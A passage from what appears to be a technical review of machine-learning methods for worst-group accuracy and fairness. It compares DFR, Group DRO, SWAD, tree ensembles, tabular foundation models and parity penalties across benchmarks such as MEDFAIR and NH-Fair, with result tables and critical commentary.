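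On Waterbirds, CRT scores only 76.3%, far below DFR's 89.0%, probably because the backgrounds are balanced in the validation set. DFR refits the classifier on these validation images, so balancing the two classes also balances all four groups, even though DFR uses no group labels.

CXRMultisite shows how balancing classes can go wrong. The task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Only 1.7% of the patients have pneumonia, and 90% of these come from one hospital, while 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. ERM predicts that every patient is healthy, so it is 98.3% accurate but detects no pneumonia.

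DFR averages 90.4% accuracy over the two classes and 50.4% over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, and its worst-group accuracy is 0.6%. A classifier that used only the hospital would score 90%, 50% and 0% on these measures. The model never detected pneumonia before DFR was applied, and DFR seems to have made it predict the diagnosis from the hospital.

### Balancing the classifier or the features

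Yang and colleagues trained a network's features and final classifier separately to find out which part needs balancing. They trained each part in the ordinary way, with balanced batches, or with a reweighted loss, and tried the combinations on every dataset. They grouped the datasets by dominant shift and found the following changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in points.

| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
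|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Classifier only | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, balancing the classifier gives large gains and balancing the features gives none. This fits the idea behind last-layer retraining, that ERM has already learnt useful features. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the features does help, and the researchers argue from this that ERM's features are not good enough there. But the gain is only 1.1 points, with no margin of error given, so the evidence is weak.

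The zero for the classifier under attribute imbalance is also less informative than it looks. Unless the paper states otherwise, its results are for the setting without group labels, where balancing means balancing the classes. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size, so balancing them changes very little. The same applies to unseen attributes. On ImageNetBG and Living17, where the classes are equal in size, class reweighting scores exactly the same as ERM on every measure. Without group labels, many of the methods are equivalent to ERM on these datasets, which is why they fail to beat it.

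### Rare attributes and unseen attributes

With group labels, Group DRO beats ERM on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets listed only under attribute imbalance (rare attributes). On MultiNLI, Group DRO with labels for training and validation scores 76.0% against ERM's 66.8%, and its average accuracy is no lower than ERM's. Without group labels, it scores 64.1%, slightly below ERM. On MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset where the groups combine race, sex and diagnosis, Group DRO with labels scores 74.4% and ERM 68.9%.

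Yang and colleagues describe the improvements under attribute imbalance as small in all three settings. That seems too pessimistic for methods that have the labels. Choosing models by test accuracy in this setting probably inflates the gains a little, but the ERM models were chosen the same way, and a nine-point lead is too large for that alone to explain. However, Group DRO lost 1.3 points of average accuracy on MIMIC-CXR.

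No method convincingly beats ERM on unseen attributes. CRT beats it by 1.4 points on ImageNetBG, but most other methods only match ERM or do worse. Knowing the groups cannot help much here, since the groups that matter have no training examples.

The other two datasets with unseen attributes are poor tests. On Living17, where the researchers trained the network from scratch, ERM's average accuracy is 27.7%, so the models have not learnt the basic task well. NICO++ has about 350 groups with around 50 test images each, so one image changes a group's accuracy by two points, and the lowest score among so many small groups depends a good deal on luck. ERM's score on NICO++ has a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs, which is more than DFR's gain.

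### The effect of the selection rule

ERM would have scored lower under a more common rule for choosing a training checkpoint. Yang and colleagues compared several such rules that don't use group labels. For each rule, they measured how far the chosen checkpoint's worst-group test accuracy fell below that of the best checkpoint.

On six representative datasets, choosing models by overall validation accuracy led to an average drop of 15.0 points, compared with 1.8 points when choosing by the accuracy of the worst class. Over all 12 datasets, the drops were 10.2 and 2.4 points, and worst-class accuracy was the best rule on ten of them.

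The difference between the two selection rules is again largest where classes are unequal in size. On CheXpert, choosing checkpoints by overall accuracy lowered performance by 30.9 points, compared with 0.4 points for worst-class accuracy. On ImageNetBG, where classes are equal in size, the losses were 0.9 and 0.7 points. Worst-class accuracy is low for checkpoints that do poorly on the rare class, and computing it requires only the ordinary labels.

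### What the gains cost

Higher worst-group accuracy often comes with lower precision. The precision for a class is the share of examples assigned to it that belong to it, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative relationship between worst-class precision and worst-group accuracy, which they call a fundamental trade-off. The four datasets where DFR gains most show how it arises. All figures are percentages and come from the setting without group labels.

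| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | ERM | 24.2 | 60.3 | 85.2 |
| MIMICNotes | DFR | 67.3 | 21.0 | 81.0 |
| CheXpert | ERM | 41.7 | 42.3 | 85.4 |
| CheXpert | DFR | 75.8 | 28.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | ERM | 57.6 | 76.3 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | DFR | 73.7 | 69.4 | 98.2 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 60.7 | 91.0 |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 89.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 |

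AUC, which does not depend on the decision threshold, hardly changes on CheXpert and CelebA and falls on MIMICNotes. On these three datasets, DFR does not separate the classes any better overall. It mostly assigns more examples to the rare class, and changing the ERM model's decision threshold would probably give much of the same gain. On Waterbirds, however, precision and AUC both rise. This makes the trade-off look less fundamental than Yang and colleagues suggest.

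Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which errors do more harm. In CheXpert, the rare class is patients with no sign of disease, about 10% of the total. Based on the reported figures, out of every 1,000 patients, ERM wrongly clears about 60 who have an abnormal X-ray, and DFR about 190. DFR has much better worst-group accuracy, but a hospital that used the model to decide which X-rays a doctor can skip would be safer with ERM at its default threshold.

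DFR's confidence is also less reliable than ERM's on this dataset. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 25.6 points for DFR and 5.0 for ERM.

### Larger pretraining datasets

As with new domains, pretraining data can matter as much as the method. Yang and colleagues compared ViT-B networks, all pretrained with labels but on different datasets. They found these worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, again without group labels.

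| Pretraining data | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images) | 49.4 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram images) | 82.7 | 88.6 |

DFR's lead falls from 31.8 points to 5.9, but on CheXpert it is still 18.8 points with the largest pretraining dataset. Better pretraining may make a network less dependent on backgrounds, but it does not correct a model's bias toward the common class. Factors other than dataset size also matter, since ERM scores only 26.5% on Waterbirds with CLIP's 400 million pretraining images.

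### Newer methods

Later gains on these datasets are mostly small when the comparison includes the strongest earlier methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes SCER, which needs group labels during training. SCER uses the mean features of each group to compute two directions. The spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, is the average difference between backgrounds (or other attributes) within a class. The core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, is the average difference between classes with the same background.

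In a simplified model, the researchers show that the worst group's error is typically

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The quantity $s$ is the size of the spurious direction multiplied by its correlation with the classifier's weights, and $c$ is the same for the core direction. The error falls as $s$ shrinks and $c$ grows. SCER therefore trains on the worst-group loss plus $\lambda_{\text{spur}}s - \lambda_{\text{core}}c$, where the two $\lambda$ values are hyperparameters.

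Park and colleagues report that their method has the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, tied with one other method on CelebA. Their main comparison on images omits DFR, but SubpopBench provides scores for DFR using group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |

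SCER is far ahead of ERM but at most 1.3 points ahead of DFR. On a version of Colored MNIST, it beats Group DRO by 0.5 points. All four image datasets test spurious correlations. SCER also has reported gains on the language datasets CivilComments and MultiNLI, so the benefit may extend to rare attributes. None of the datasets tests unseen attributes, the setting where SubpopBench found the least progress.

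Another recent line of work changes the data instead of the training method. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, ask whether groups need to be equally common in the training data. They analyse a mathematical model with one feature that truly indicates the class and another, equally easy to detect, that may be spuriously correlated with it. With four equal groups, the best classifier ignores the spurious feature and is 92.1% accurate. They then varied the mix over a grid of 117,649 combinations, about a tenth of which gave at least 91.8% accuracy.

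That accuracy is an average over the four groups, so accuracy on the worst group could still be noticeably lower with an unequal mix. Still, the result suggests that people collecting more data don't need to balance the groups exactly. Pan and colleagues instead use the slope of the accuracy function to decide which groups to add data to first.

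## Do fairness methods raise accuracy for the worst-served group?

Fairness methods usually don't raise accuracy for the worst-served group by much if the groups are social groups, such as age bands or sexes. In benchmarks on medical images and on tables of personal data, a good model trained with ERM serves the worst-off group about as well as methods designed to help that group. The main contrary evidence is an October 2026 study of tabular data, in which robust training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 25 points. That study defined its groups by the label as well as the attribute, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

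### MEDFAIR

For MEDFAIR (ICLR 2023), Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets. The images include chest X-rays, photographs of skin and retinas, CT scans and brain MRIs. Each task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has glaucoma. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time.

The study compared ERM with ten other algorithms, all using the same small network, ResNet-18. Resampling draws equally from every group, and DomainInd trains a separate final classifier for each group. LAFTR, CFair and LNL are adversarial methods. EnD and ODR are meant to separate information about the group from information about the disease. Group DRO, SWAD and SAM come from research on robustness. SAM looks for parameters whose close neighbours also have a low loss.

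The main measure is AUC within each group, which is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one from the same group. AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so it does not rise when a model simply assigns more patients to the rare class, which accounted for much of DFR's gain on CheXpert. Equal AUCs can also hide unfairness, because a shared threshold may still miss far more disease in one group than in another.

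Under ERM, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups depended mostly on the attribute. It averaged about 10 points for age across eight datasets and 2.4 points for sex across seven. For race, it was below one point on two collections of chest X-rays. Fairness methods therefore often had little gap to close on this measure.

Some of the larger gaps were measured on very few patients. The largest gap, 24.9 points, is between younger and older patients in PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs. Judging from the dataset's statistics, its test set should contain about three diseased images from the younger group. In HAM10000, the youngest of the five age bands seems to have only one malignant image in the whole dataset.

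The table gives each method's average rank for worst-group AUC, where 1 is best and 11 is worst. The in-distribution ranks cover 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. The out-of-distribution ranks cover eight combinations, in which the researchers trained models on one collection of X-rays or brain scans and tested them on another.

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
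| SWAD | 2.79 | 1.75 |
| LAFTR | 4.55 | 6.38 |
| ODR | 4.79 | 5.12 |
| ERM | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Group DRO | 5.69 | 8.25 |
| Resampling | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| CFair | 6.60 | 7.19 |
| LNL | 7.05 | 7.88 |
| DomainInd | 7.10 | 6.00 |
| SAM | 7.83 | 7.25 |
| EnD | 8.19 | 6.81 |

No method was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUC, the gap between groups or overall AUC, either in distribution or on new data. LAFTR and ODR ranked slightly above ERM in distribution but below it on new data. Only SWAD ranked above ERM in both settings.

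The significance test was too weak to rule out a real advantage for SWAD. By the standard formula for this test, a method's average rank in distribution had to be about 3.6 places better than ERM's to be significant, and SWAD's was 2.3 places better. Out of distribution, the required difference was about 5.3 places, which no method could have reached because ERM's average rank was 3.88 and the best possible rank is 1.

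The scores themselves are more favourable to SWAD. On the four datasets with more than 9,000 images, SWAD had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM in all nine comparisons, by 3.1 points on average. Most of that gain came from HAM10000 and from age groups in CheXpert, and the other six gains were about one point or less. SWAD did worse than ERM in four comparisons on smaller datasets, three of them on datasets with fewer than 600 images. When the researchers trained on one X-ray collection and tested on the other, SWAD led in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.4 points.

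SWAD averages a network's weights over training and does not use group labels. Zong and colleagues suggest that it does well because it does not target a particular source of bias. Medical datasets mix several sources, such as unequal group sizes, spurious correlations and wrong labels, and a method aimed at one can fail when others are present. SWAD often improves results for every group, which can leave the gap between them as wide as before or wider. Its average rank for the size of the gap was 6.41, worse than ERM's 5.64.

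Some fairness methods did much worse than one would expect. For age groups in CheXpert, resampling had a worst-group AUC of 61.2%, 17 points below ERM, although it changes only how often each group appears in training. The paper doesn't explain this result, and a fault in the set-up seems as likely as a real effect.

MEDFAIR also compared three rules for selecting a model. The first picks the model with the best overall performance. The second picks the model with the highest worst-group AUC from those where no group could do better without another doing worse. The third picks the model closest to an ideal point, made up of the best AUC that any model achieved for each group. For ERM, selecting by worst-group AUC was significantly better for the worst group than selecting by overall performance, without a significant loss in overall AUC. But the median gain was small, at 0.4 points, leaving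 out two comparisons for which the paper gives conflicting figures.

### Other medical comparisons

Studies of hospital records found much the same. In *An empirical characterization of fair machine learning for clinical risk prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2021) found that penalising differences between groups' predictions made models worse within nearly every group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested methods designed to improve predictions for the worst-served patients. For each group, with few exceptions, none of these methods did better than standard training on all the data.

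Zong and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no method that outperformed simple data balancing on chest X-rays. This differs slightly from finding that no method beats ERM, because balancing is itself a departure from ERM, and it ranked below ERM in MEDFAIR. Zhang and colleagues also had a radiologist relabel part of CheXpert and found far more labelling errors in some groups than in others. If the test labels for one group are often wrong, even a perfect classifier will score poorly on that group.

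*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tests networks that edit X-rays to remove visible signs of a patient's age or sex, instead of changing the training objective. The transformer version gave about the same worst-group AUC as unmodified images and balanced sampling, while an older convolutional version ranked last. The six strategies compared did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between groups. Results are similar on more general images. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, methods rarely improve worst-group accuracy over ERM by more than two points.

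Better data may help more than a different objective. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) uses intensive care records to compare adding data from other sources with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's outputs. In every case, the best choice of added data without calibration gave better accuracy for patient groups than the worst choice with calibration. This shows that calibration does not make up for a poor choice of data, but not that calibration is useless.

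### Tree ensembles on tabular data

Most decisions about loans, benefits or school support use tables of facts about people, not images. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight such datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The tasks include predicting income, diabetes and reoffending. Two binary attributes, usually race and sex, divide each dataset into four groups.

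The comparison had four families:

- Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees: XGBoost, LightGBM, GBM and random forests. All of them minimise average loss and ignore the groups.
- Fairness methods that change the data, the training or the outputs, each with GBM as the underlying model.
- Seven robust training methods, including Group DRO, each with a standard neural network.
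- Simple baselines: logistic regression, support vector machines, and the same kind of neural network trained with ERM.

Tree ensembles matched or beat the fairness and robustness methods on all eight datasets, in overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than the robust methods in both overall and worst-group accuracy. The trees had lower worst-group accuracy than another method on only two datasets. A robust method led on Adult, a dataset of census records, and a fairness method led on crime data, but neither lead was statistically significant.

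Trees also took far less compute to train. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, or about seven seconds each. A sweep of 3,250 configurations of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

The trees probably succeed because they are more accurate on tabular data. Across models and datasets, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87, so whatever improves one tends to improve the other. When Gardner and colleagues selected models by a more specialised measure, CVaR (the average loss on the worst-predicted examples), worst-group accuracy dropped significantly for Group DRO and a related method but hardly changed for XGBoost.

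These results show the risk of testing a new method only against weak baselines. If a new loss function makes a neural network more accurate for the worst-served group than ERM does, but XGBoost is more accurate than both, nobody working with that tabular dataset has a reason to use the new loss. Earlier papers on robust training had largely compared their methods only with other neural networks.

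But the study doesn't show that ERM is a better objective than Group DRO, because it tested the robust methods on neural networks and never on trees. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, the neural network may have limited their performance. The fairness methods, by contrast, used GBM as their underlying model and still failed to beat the tree ensembles convincingly, so their results are better evidence about the methods themselves.

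Gardner and colleagues thought that robust losses could not be used with existing methods for training trees. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) overcomes a similar obstacle for parity by building a penalty on differences between groups' predictions into the training of LightGBM, and reports better trade-offs between accuracy and parity than the alternatives. This suggests that the missing experiment, robust training with trees, is feasible, though it does not show whether accuracy rises for the worst-served group.

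### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are now strong competitors to tree ensembles. These networks are pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic ones. To make predictions for a new table, they take its labelled training rows as context and normally need no further training. TabPFN, the best-known example, in effect gives each training row an attention weight and calculates the probability of a label as the total weight of the rows with that label.

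A model that predicts by attending to training rows can be inaccurate for rare groups. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data in which two of four groups supplied 90% of the training rows. For a typical test example from one of the rare groups, only 23% of the attention weight fell on rows from its own group. Accuracy averaged about 66% over the four groups but was 31% in the worst group.

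DR-TFM adjusts these weights. It clusters the training rows within each class to guess the groups, then applies Group DRO to 8,320 of TabPFN's 53 million parameters. In the simulation, this raised the typical share of attention on a rare example's own group to 56%.

The researchers then tested DR-TFM and 30 other methods on real data. The table shows some of their results, averaged over five datasets on income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. GEORGE also clusters rows to guess the groups, but trains an ordinary neural network. CVaR-DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. Its scores come from an earlier paper.

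| Method | Model | Given true groups? | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Mean over groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Neural network | No | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| CVaR-DRO | Neural network | No | 45.6 | 69.1 |
| GEORGE | Neural network | No | 62.9 | 72.7 |
| Group DRO | Neural network | Yes | 71.8 | 76.5 |
| XGBoost | Trees | No | 46.0 | 72.9 |
| TabPFN | Foundation model | No | 47.9 | 73.8 |
| DR-TFM | Foundation model | No | 72.6 | 79.3 |
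| TabICL | Foundation model | No | 47.5 | 73.6 |
| TabICL, balanced context | Foundation model | Yes | 72.0 | 80.1 |

Here robust training clearly beats strong standard models. Group DRO scores 25.8 points above XGBoost, even though it uses a plain neural network. Balancing the groups among the rows given to TabICL produces almost the same result as DR-TFM, without any training. Group DRO and the balanced version of TabICL are both baselines, so the evidence for the gain does not depend on the researchers' own method.

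A difference in model class doesn't explain the effect, because Kim and colleagues updated the same 8,320 parameters with both methods. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with DR-TFM. The two versions also used different selection rules, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

Raising worst-group accuracy seems to require some information about the groups, even if it is only guessed. CVaR-DRO, which uses no group information, barely improves on ERM. In a separate test on TabPFN, every setting that put extra weight on high-loss rows gave lower worst-group accuracy than the average loss did. The quality of the guess also matters, since DR-TFM's score fell to 61.4% when it used eight clusters per class instead of two.

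Gains were smaller on US census data from three states, where the task was again to predict income. When training and testing used the same state, accuracy in the worst group averaged 66.1% for XGBoost, 71.1% for DR-TFM and 78.0% for Group DRO with true groups. In Massachusetts, DR-TFM was 5.5 points less accurate than XGBoost.

Methods that build parity into a foundation model have shown no comparable benefit. On average over 12 tasks, the models in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had more equal outputs but were 3.5% to 10.7% less accurate than TabPFN, XGBoost and logistic regression. When overall accuracy on a dataset falls, accuracy must fall for at least one group.

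### How the choice of groups changes the answer

The two tabular studies report nearly opposite results on the Adult dataset. Gardner and colleagues found no method significantly better than tree ensembles for the worst group, while Kim and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 52.6% for XGBoost and 73.9% for Group DRO. The main difference is that Gardner and colleagues group people by race and sex alone. Kim and colleagues pair one attribute at a time with the label, so women with high incomes and women with low incomes are separate groups.

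Suppose 10% of the women in a dataset have high incomes, and a model is right about 98% of the low earners but only 50% of the high earners. Its overall accuracy for women is then 93.2%. A method that finds more of the high earners can greatly raise accuracy on high earners while leaving overall accuracy for women unchanged or lowering it.

Much of the gain that Kim and colleagues report may therefore come from correcting for rare classes, as it did for DFR on several image datasets. On the credit data, TabPFN's accuracy averages 64.8% over the four groups but is only 31.1% in the worst. A model would get roughly these scores if it correctly classified nearly all clients who repay and about a third of those who default.

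Fine-tuning TabPFN with extra weight on the rare class raised worst-group accuracy only to 48.4%, which seems to count against this explanation. But the weights may not have had much effect, because this kind of fine-tuning hardly changed TabPFN's average score even without them, and the weighted results varied widely between runs on two of the datasets. A tree ensemble with class weights or an adjusted threshold would have been a better check, but the 30 baselines don't include one.

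The right grouping depends on the harm in question. If a bank wrongly refuses loans to people who would repay, the relevant accuracy is the accuracy among those people, and an average over all women or all older applicants can hide the problem. But approving more applicants usually means approving more who will default. Kim and colleagues' two measures can be misleading about the effect of these extra defaults because they ignore group size. A bank would also need the ordinary error rates to judge whether approving more applicants was worthwhile.

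## Do fairness methods make groups more equal, and at what cost?

Fairness methods often make groups more equal on the parity measure they are designed to improve. On images, methods that add a parity penalty to the loss nearly always beat ERM on demographic parity and equalised odds. The gains usually come with lower accuracy, often for the worse-served group as well as the better-served one. On tabular data, giving each group its own decision threshold seems to work at least as well as changing how the model is trained.

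### NH-Fair

In February 2026, Tan and colleagues published NH-Fair, a benchmark that tests whether methods can narrow the gaps between groups without harming any group. It compares ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Four show people, and the tasks are to recognise wavy hair (CelebA), sex (UTKFace), one of seven ethnic categories (FairFace) or whether a face is visible (Facet). HAM10000 and Fitz17k contain skin images, and the seventh dataset is Waterbirds. Each dataset has two groups, such as men and women, or patients with lighter and darker skin.

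The researchers tuned every method separately on every dataset, each time running 100 to 200 trials that varied the optimiser, the learning rate and the method's own settings. All methods used the same pretrained ResNet-18. The results are averages over five runs, and the benchmark took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

A method does no harm, by the benchmark's definition, if no group has a higher expected loss than it has under ERM:

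$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ERM}}) \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

To apply this, the researchers first chose an ERM model by its distance from an ideal point, as in MEDFAIR's third selection rule. They then compared each method's models with this baseline on validation data, using accuracy, or AUC for the skin datasets:

- If any models did better than ERM for both groups, they took the one with the smallest gap.
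- Otherwise, they looked for models that helped the worse-served group at the expense of the better-served one, and again took the smallest gap.
- If there were none of these either, they took the model closest to ERM among those that did worse for both groups.
- They never chose a model that helped the better-served group and harmed the other.

The choices often gave different results on test data. Of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, 29 improved results for both groups, 39 made them worse for both, 9 helped only the worse-served group, and 13 helped only the better-served one. Some of these changes are due to chance, since many are a fraction of a point and a lucky training run tends to help both groups.

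### How the verdict depends on the measure

The table shows on how many of the seven datasets some of the methods scored better than ERM.

| Method | Accuracy or AUC | Worst group | Gap in accuracy or AUC | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCDP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| GapReg | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixup | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| FSCL | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| RandAugment | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
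| Group DRO | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

GapReg and MCDP are both parity penalties, and MCDP targets the largest local difference between the groups' score distributions. They beat ERM on equalised odds in 13 of their 14 comparisons, but on worst-group performance in only four. The other 11 methods beat ERM on equalised odds in 35 of 76 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

FSCL has the most consistent results. It trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class, regardless of group. It still lost about one percentage point of accuracy on CelebA and FairFace.

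### HAM10000 as a worked case

The table shows five methods on HAM10000, where the groups are patients under 60 and older patients. The parity columns show 100 minus the gap, so higher is better. OxonFair adjusts a trained model's outputs, and bias mimicking resamples the training data to break the link between group and label.

| Method | AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap in AUC | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
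|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.35 | 84.67 | 4.11 | 81.48 | 86.79 |
| GapReg | 84.97 | 82.57 | 3.07 | 96.74 | 98.15 |
| MCDP | 82.96 | 80.29 | 3.10 | 99.58 | 99.52 |
| OxonFair | 88.46 | 83.83 | 5.46 | 99.34 | 99.27 |
| Bias mimicking | 89.54 | 86.49 | 3.04 | 78.41 | 85.65 |

GapReg raises the equalised-odds score by 11.4 points, or by 10.0 points using the ERM score of 88.17 that Tan and colleagues give elsewhere. But AUC falls by 3.1 points for the better-served group, from 88.78 to 85.64, and by 2.1 points for the worse-served one. The gap between the groups narrows only because the better-served group loses more. The five runs vary enough that the worse-served group's loss could be chance, but the gain in equalised odds is too large to be explained by chance.

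Bias mimicking has the best overall AUC, the best worst-group AUC and the smallest gap in AUC, but it scores below ERM on both parity measures.

MCDP's near-perfect parity scores are a warning sign. Suppose a classifier has the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$ in both groups, and that a share $\pi_a$ of the lesions in group $a$ is malignant. The classifier then flags a share $\pi_a t + (1-\pi_a) f$ of that group, so the difference between the groups is

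$$(t - f)(\pi_{\text{old}} - \pi_{\text{young}}).$$

Because skin cancer is more common in older people, flagging rates can be equal here only if $t = f$, which means that a flag gives no information about whether a lesion is malignant. If malignancy were 20 points more common among the older patients, MCDP's scores would imply that its true and false positive rates differ by at most 7 points. MCDP probably flags almost no lesions, or almost all of them. The selection rule would not prevent this, because AUC does not depend on the decision threshold. OxonFair's scores show the same pattern.

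Waterbirds has no such conflict, because the test set is balanced and a perfect classifier would also have perfect parity. DFR raises the equalised-odds score there from 66.5 to 97.8 and accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8%. Tan and colleagues warn that datasets like this can make fairness problems look easier than they are.

### Augmentation and ordinary training choices

Tan and colleagues conclude that data augmentation consistently improves parity without lowering performance, but their results support only the claim about performance. RandAugment has higher accuracy or AUC than ERM on all seven datasets, and its worst-group performance is higher on six and equal on the other. But its gap between groups is wider than ERM's on five datasets, and its equalised-odds score is higher on only four. Most of the differences in the gap are smaller than the variation between runs. Overall, RandAugment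 slightly improves performance for both groups and leaves them about as unequal as before.

Adding RandAugment to a fairness method has given mixed results. On UTKFace, Group DRO with RandAugment beat ERM on all five measures. On HAM10000, RandAugment raised MCDP's worst-group AUC from 80.3 to 84.4 but lowered its equalised-odds score from 99.5 to 92.8.

When models were trained with ERM, pretrained weights raised overall performance, especially on small datasets, but did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. The choice of optimiser caused more variation than batch size or network depth in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. On HAM10000, worst-group AUC ranged from 81.7 with Adam to 84.7 with SGD. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 83.7% with SGD to 87.1% with Adagrad.

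Network depth had little effect on most datasets, but Waterbirds was again an exception. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.2% to 88.5% and its equalised-odds score from 66.5 to 80.6.

The main comparison also did not use the strongest ERM baseline, because its search covered only Adam and SGD. ERM with either AdamW or Adagrad does better than RandAugment on both Fitz17k and Waterbirds, overall and for the worst group. RandAugment might improve with those optimisers too.

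### Larger vision-language models

Tan and colleagues tested whether models trained on far more data treat groups more equally. They used vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, without fine-tuning them. The table shows averages over the five datasets without medical images, for the smallest and largest model in each of four families.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Equalised odds |
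|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 87.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 | 70.8 | 7.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 77.4 | 2.9 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 78.4 | 3.4 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 67.3 | 10.5 | 89.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 75.8 | 3.2 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 | 74.5 | 10.1 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 91.3 |

The larger version has higher accuracy and a better equalised-odds score in every family, but the gap in accuracy narrows only for Gemma.

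Even the better parity scores can be misleading. As LLaVA grows, its equalised-odds score on CelebA rises from 88.8 to 97.4, but its accuracy falls from 50.2% to 44.8%, which is worse than random guessing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Earlier comparisons, mostly on tabular data

Tests on tabular data had already shown that many methods fail to improve even the fairness measures. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 12 methods (17 counting variants) on eight tasks, each pairing one of five datasets with one protected attribute. They scored the results on four fairness measures and 11 performance measures, such as accuracy and precision.

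The fairness methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the fairness measure. They significantly lowered performance in 53% of cases. In 25% of cases, both fairness and performance got worse. The most successful method had the best trade-off between the two in only 30% of cases.

Half of the eight tasks come from two datasets with known problems, COMPAS, which contains criminal records used to predict reoffending, and a set of 1,000 German credit records from the 1970s. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used neither, citing measurement errors in COMPAS and noting that the German data do not reliably record a person's sex. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report are therefore a rough guide at best.

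FFB (2024) compares fairness methods that change the training procedure, and ABCFair (2024) compares fairness methods on tabular data. Tan and colleagues criticise FFB for tuning its methods too little and covering mainly those published before 2021, and ABCFair for using fixed hyperparameters. Poor tuning could hide a method's benefits or, if the baseline is poorly tuned, exaggerate them.

### Levelling down

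GapReg's result on HAM10000 is an example of levelling down. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that this is what to expect from large neural networks. They split the error for each group into three parts: noise in the labels ($N$), systematic error that the model cannot avoid ($B$), and error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set ($V$). The gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

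$$\left|(N_1 + B_1 + V_1) - (N_2 + B_2 + V_2)\right|.$$

A simple model makes many errors on its training data, so a fairness penalty can trade errors in one group for errors in the other. A large network can fit every training image, and image datasets usually give each image only one label. In that case, $N$ and $B$ are close to zero, and the gap is about $|V_1 - V_2|$. This part of the error appears only on new images, so a penalty computed on the training images has almost nothing to correct.

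Such penalties can still improve parity scores by making the network worse, since a useless classifier can satisfy equalised odds perfectly. The researchers suggest that some penalties may simply add noise to training. Their argument does not apply to demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

They tested this on CelebA with men and women as the groups, averaging over 13 attributes such as glasses and black hair. The table has two ERM baselines because the methods came from different codebases. Each method's baseline is the ERM row above it. All figures are percentages.

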